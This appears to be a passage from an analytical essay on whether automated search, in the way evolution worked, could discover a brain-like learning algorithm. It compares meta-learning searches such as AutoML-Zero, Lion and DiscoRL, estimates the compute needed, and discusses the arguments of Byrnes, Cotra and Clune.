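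Intelligence in other animals is one such fact. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, so the selection effect does not explain them. Shulman, in slides on the same subject, lists three explanations:

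- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily.
- Animal intelligence evolves easily, but the step from there to human intelligence is hard.
- The common ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

The last of these matters most for learning algorithms. If the common ancestor of octopuses and humans already had the essential learning rule, both inherited it, and it may have evolved only once.

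The timing of evolution provides further evidence. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. For $n$ hard steps that must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period $T$, the share that succeed by time $t$ is therefore

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

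Humans appeared after roughly 80% of Earth's habitable period had passed. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, about 21% of the planets where it evolved would get there this early, so our timing would not be unusual. If it took 100 hard steps, only about one in five billion would. A long series of extremely lucky steps is therefore very unlikely, but the timing can't rule out a few, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom quote Robin Hanson's analogy of people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, even a lock that would usually take a million years to pick takes only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average.

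We may learn more about the brain's algorithm from how evolution found it than from the fact that it did. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that evolution only makes local changes, so the algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. This would help machine search too, since the number of trials needed depends mostly on the largest step that has to happen all at once. The same commenter concedes that one innovation could still account for most of the benefit. Another adds that the modern steam engine developed gradually from cruder machines, but someone copying it piece by piece might see nothing work until the last piece was in place. The same could happen in an AI project that imitated the brain.

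### Byrnes's case against imitating evolution

Even if a search could find the algorithm, people might find it sooner by ordinary research. Byrnes (2021) expects this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). He rejects the idea that an automated search will do most of the designing of an algorithm that then learns by itself. In his preferred analogy, programmers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the genome, and training corresponds to an animal's lifetime of learning.

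He argues that automated design is best for algorithms that need little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, runs in milliseconds and has to capture what thousands of kinds of objects look like. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few general principles, and running one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If each trial takes weeks or months, developers can run only a few, so the search supplies perhaps dozens of bits of information, which is enough to set some constants but too little to design an algorithm from scratch.

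Byrnes also expects a discovered algorithm to run slowly. A search inside a large neural network can use only the operations the network performs, mostly matrix multiplication. If the algorithm needs to sort a list, the search has to build a sorting routine out of matrix multiplications, and that routine may be many times slower than ordinary code. One critic replied that developers can choose a network whose operations suit their hardware, and expected a slowdown far below tenfold.

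Another critic objected that Byrnes had ignored AutoML-Zero and similar work, and asked why the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues did not count as evolution inventing temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from successive predictions. Byrnes answered that the search had at most $2^{104}$ options, so it contributed at most 104 bits, while the rest of the agent would take him thousands of lines of code based on existing human knowledge. He added that the researchers had deliberately chosen a language that could express existing algorithms.

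Other critics pointed to GPT-3, which can often do a new task after reading a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Gradient descent on text had therefore produced a learning algorithm that nobody wrote. Byrnes accepted that this was a kind of learning but doubted that it was enough for AGI, partly because GPT-3 could take in only a limited amount of text and could not keep building on what it learned. They disagreed partly about what counts as a learning algorithm. If learning from a prompt counts, the largest outer-loop searches so far are the training runs of language models.

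Part of Byrnes's case is out of date. In 2021 he knew of no automated search for learning algorithms that had produced state-of-the-art results, but DiscoRL has since produced them. Its rule has far more than 104 bits of adjustable numbers, and nobody fully understands its predictions, so the search contributed more than a few settings. His point about the human-written parts around the search still applies, since people designed DiscoRL's agents and the form of their loss.

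Premise 1 can also be used to argue either side. A short algorithm is easier for a search to find, but it is also easier for a person to find, which raises the question of why nobody has found it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes replies that even a simple idea can take a long time to find. His example is causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant framework. Language models might find the algorithm by reasoning and experiment, without blind search, but Byrnes expects them to remain research tools like search engines.

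### What people supplied to each search

Premise 3 depends on how much of each discovery came from the search, so the table lists what people contributed. The compute figures are only roughly comparable, because an AI chip does far more arithmetic in an hour than an ordinary processor core.

| Search | Form and primitive operations | Starting point | Tasks | Human work during or after the search | Compute |
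|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Weighted sum of ten terms | Random coefficients | 20 tasks for tiny networks | Reading the formula | About 40,000 rules tested per run |
| AutoML-Zero | Three functions, 65 operations | Empty program | Pairs of image classes, compressed | Removed code, made hidden settings adjustable, tuned constants | 1.2 million core-hours per run |
| DQNReg | Operations for a loss, plus the rest of the agent | DQN's loss | Small control tasks | Picked out and analyzed the formula | 22,000 processor-hours |
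| Lion | 45 functions, a network and its gradient | AdamW | Small image and text models | Selected programs on larger tasks, halved the code, changed a decay rate | 72,000 chip-hours |
| VeLO | Network design and input features | Random weights | Generated training problems | Changed tasks and settings during the run | 2.9 million chip-hours |
| Celo2 | Input features, normalization, orthogonalization | Random weights | Images of 8 by 8 pixels | Compared designs on a language model, left the learning rate to users | 4.5 GPU-hours |
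| Disco57 | Agent's outputs, form of the loss, value function | Random weights | 57 Atari games | Chose the best version | 66,000 core-hours |
| Claude Fable 5 in the speedrun | Ordinary code and published research | Tuned Muon | One small language model | Set the statistical rules | 1,700 chip-hours |

Several of these searches rediscovered known methods, including the delta rule, backpropagation and DQN's loss. Good learning rules may be easy to find, or the researchers may have built the search space around an answer they already knew. Searching larger spaces could help distinguish these explanations, because a method that is easy to find should still turn up when the space contains many operations it doesn't need.

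The results on this test are mixed. AutoML-Zero's open space contained dozens of unnecessary operations, and evolution still found gradient descent for a single layer, normalized gradients and averaged weights. But it found backpropagation through a hidden layer only in the restricted space. This is good evidence that blind search can find simple learning rules without much guidance, but not that it can find backpropagation, which nearly all modern AI depends on, the same way.

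The searches that found the delta rule, DQNReg and Lion also had little left to find, about 20 bits each. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that a search with a practical amount of compute can find about 20 bits at a time. AutoML-Zero found more, using about $10^{13}$ trials that each took less than a millisecond. Premise 3 is true of rules that are close to what people already know or that take little compute to test, but a brain-like learning algorithm may not meet either condition.

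### The number of candidates and the cost of scoring one

The computation a search needs is roughly the number of candidates multiplied by the computation needed to score each one. Machine searches have kept the computation per candidate small, but the brain's learning algorithm shows its full ability only over years of experience.

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a brain performs the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second, and that judging a learning algorithm takes 30 years of experience, or about $10^9$ seconds. Scoring one candidate then takes $10^{24}$ operations. An H100 chip performs up to about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so a million of them running at full speed would need the following times:

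| Number of candidates | Total operations | Time on a million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000, as in one run of the Lion search | $2.5 \times 10^{28}$ | 10 months |
| 50 million, for 50 successive gaps of 20 bits | $5 \times 10^{31}$ | 1,600 years |
| $10^{13}$, as in AutoML-Zero | $10^{37}$ | 320 million years |

The first row assumes the search starts as close to its goal as AdamW was to Lion. The second assumes a 1,000-bit algorithm in which every 20 bits bring a measurable improvement. The third assumes that searching from an empty program is no harder than it was for AutoML-Zero, though the target is far more ambitious.

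Elapsed time is a further obstacle, because evolution needs the results of one generation before it can breed the next. One run of the Lion search tested about 100 programs at a time, over about 250 successive rounds. If scoring a candidate took two weeks instead of 20 minutes, those 250 rounds would take nearly ten years.

Both the brain's speed and the time needed are uncertain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a brain-like algorithm could reach human level with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. Training PaLM, a large Google model from that year, took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. At a thousandth of that per candidate, a search with 25,000 evaluations, like Lion's, would take about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, 25 times as many as PaLM. One critic in the comments expects early versions of such an algorithm to need perhaps 1,000 times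 as much computation as a human lifetime, in which case the same search would take $2.5 \times 10^{31}$ operations. The two totals differ by a factor of 400,000, so nobody can yet say whether such a search is feasible.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to repeat evolution in her 2020 report on AI timelines. This was one of several biological comparisons in the report, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the evolution anchor assumes training a transformative AI would take as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied about $10^{16}$ seconds by $10^{25}$ operations a second to get $10^{41}$ operations. This equals $10^{17}$ human lifetimes at the rate used above, and a million H100s would need three trillion years to perform it.

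Cotra meant this as an upper bound and thought the true requirement was probably many orders of magnitude lower. Her model also allowed better algorithms to reduce the figure over time, to about $10^{36}$. In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed the estimate in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Their best guess lowers the upper bound to $1.79 \times 10^{40}$, a less than sixfold reduction that hardly affects the comparison.

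Nuño Sempere raised a more serious objection in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*. Cotra counted the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate the world around them, which evolution didn't have to simulate. Her figure may therefore not be an upper bound.

Shulman and Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2012. Assuming $10^{25}$ neurons and a billion years of evolution, they estimated that a computer would need to perform between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations a second to repeat it all in one year, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The lower figure comes to about $3 \times 10^{38}$ operations over the year, but multiplying their own inputs for the simplest neurons gives about $3 \times 10^{41}$, close to Cotra's estimate. Much of natural selection went into traits such as disease resistance, and harmful mutations kept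 recurring. They thought that avoiding such waste could cut the computation by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, with no good way to tell which.

### Can cheap tasks replace a lifetime of learning?

A search could avoid most of this computation by testing candidates on proxy tasks first. Suppose, again only for illustration, that it runs 25,000 candidates on a test of $10^{18}$ operations each, the best 250 on a test of $10^{21}$, and the best three for a full lifetime of $10^{24}$. The total is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, over 7,000 times fewer than running every candidate for a full lifetime. The Lion team selected programs in similar stages.

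The saving depends on whether the small tests rank candidates correctly. In this example, an algorithm that would be excellent over a lifetime is discarded if it falls outside the top 1% on the first test. Celo2 shows that an optimizer can carry over to models a million times larger than those used to find it, though people had removed the step size from what it had to learn. In Lion's search, by contrast, about half of the runs meta-overfitted early. The brain's most valuable abilities may include learning from very few examples, which a short test can measure, and building on knowledge for decades, which it can't.

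Rewarding learning instead of built-in knowledge is also hard. Byrnes gives the example of an algorithm that must read a biology textbook and answer questions about it. It can succeed by learning from the book or by knowing the subject beforehand, and the more it already knows, the less it gains from learning. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is far too small to hold most of what a person learns in a lifetime. In machine search, a limit on program length or a wide variety of tasks can have the same effect, as Chalmers and AutoML-Zero found.

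The test environment also has to be rich enough. Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning could be far more efficient than a copy of nature. A skeptic might reply that general intelligence evolved only because the physical world is so varied, and that simulating that world realistically would take far more computation. DiscoRL's results support both views to some extent. Video games were enough to produce a rule that worked in new environments, but adding more varied games probably made the rule more general.

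Some searches avoid scoring whole lifetimes. DiscoRL's outer loop adjusted its rule while the agents were still learning, and finding the best version of Disco57 took only as much experience as three ordinary experiments. If the same held for human-scale learning, three lifetimes in each of 100 environments would take $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, plus the considerable computation needed to backpropagate through the agents' updates. But evaluating a rule over only a few updates brings back the short-horizon bias. PES removes this bias for learned optimizers, though nobody has shown that it works for learning that lasts years.

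### Clune's case for outer-loop search

In *AI-GAs* (short for AI-generating algorithms), the computer scientist Jeff Clune argued in 2019 that AI researchers should put more effort into such searches, even though they require a lot of computation. He contrasts them with the manual approach, in which researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence and then combine them. Nobody knows how many blocks are missing, and combining dozens of them into a working system could be extremely difficult. Clune also notes that people designed the features for image classifiers by hand until learned features worked better. He expects the same to happen to network structures and learning algorithms as computers get faster.

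Clune's proposal has three parts: searching for network structures, searching for learning algorithms, and automatically generating the environments in which systems learn. The last part addresses the problem of proxy tasks, since a system eventually learns all it can from a fixed set of tasks. Clune thought either his approach or the competing one could produce general AI first, and that the field was investing too little in his.

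In the 2021 discussion of Byrnes's post, one commenter said that opinions of Clune's paper differed and that the term AI-GA had not caught on. Another thought that slow progress in meta-learning was a modest reason to expect a fully automated search to take longer. This commenter had raised their guess from about $10^{28}$ operations to $10^{33}$, which is within the range of the illustrative totals above.

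Later work has made progress on the second and third parts of the proposal, but mostly separately. DiscoRL found a strong learning rule in environments that people had made. GREMLIN used random neural networks as environments, and its rule did much worse than DQN on most human-designed games. Language models have blurred Clune's distinction between manual and automated research. The agents in the speedrun searched automatically but built on methods that people had invented. This let them avoid much of the computation that blind search needs, but their success is not evidence for premise 4 in its original form, which relies on trial and selection.
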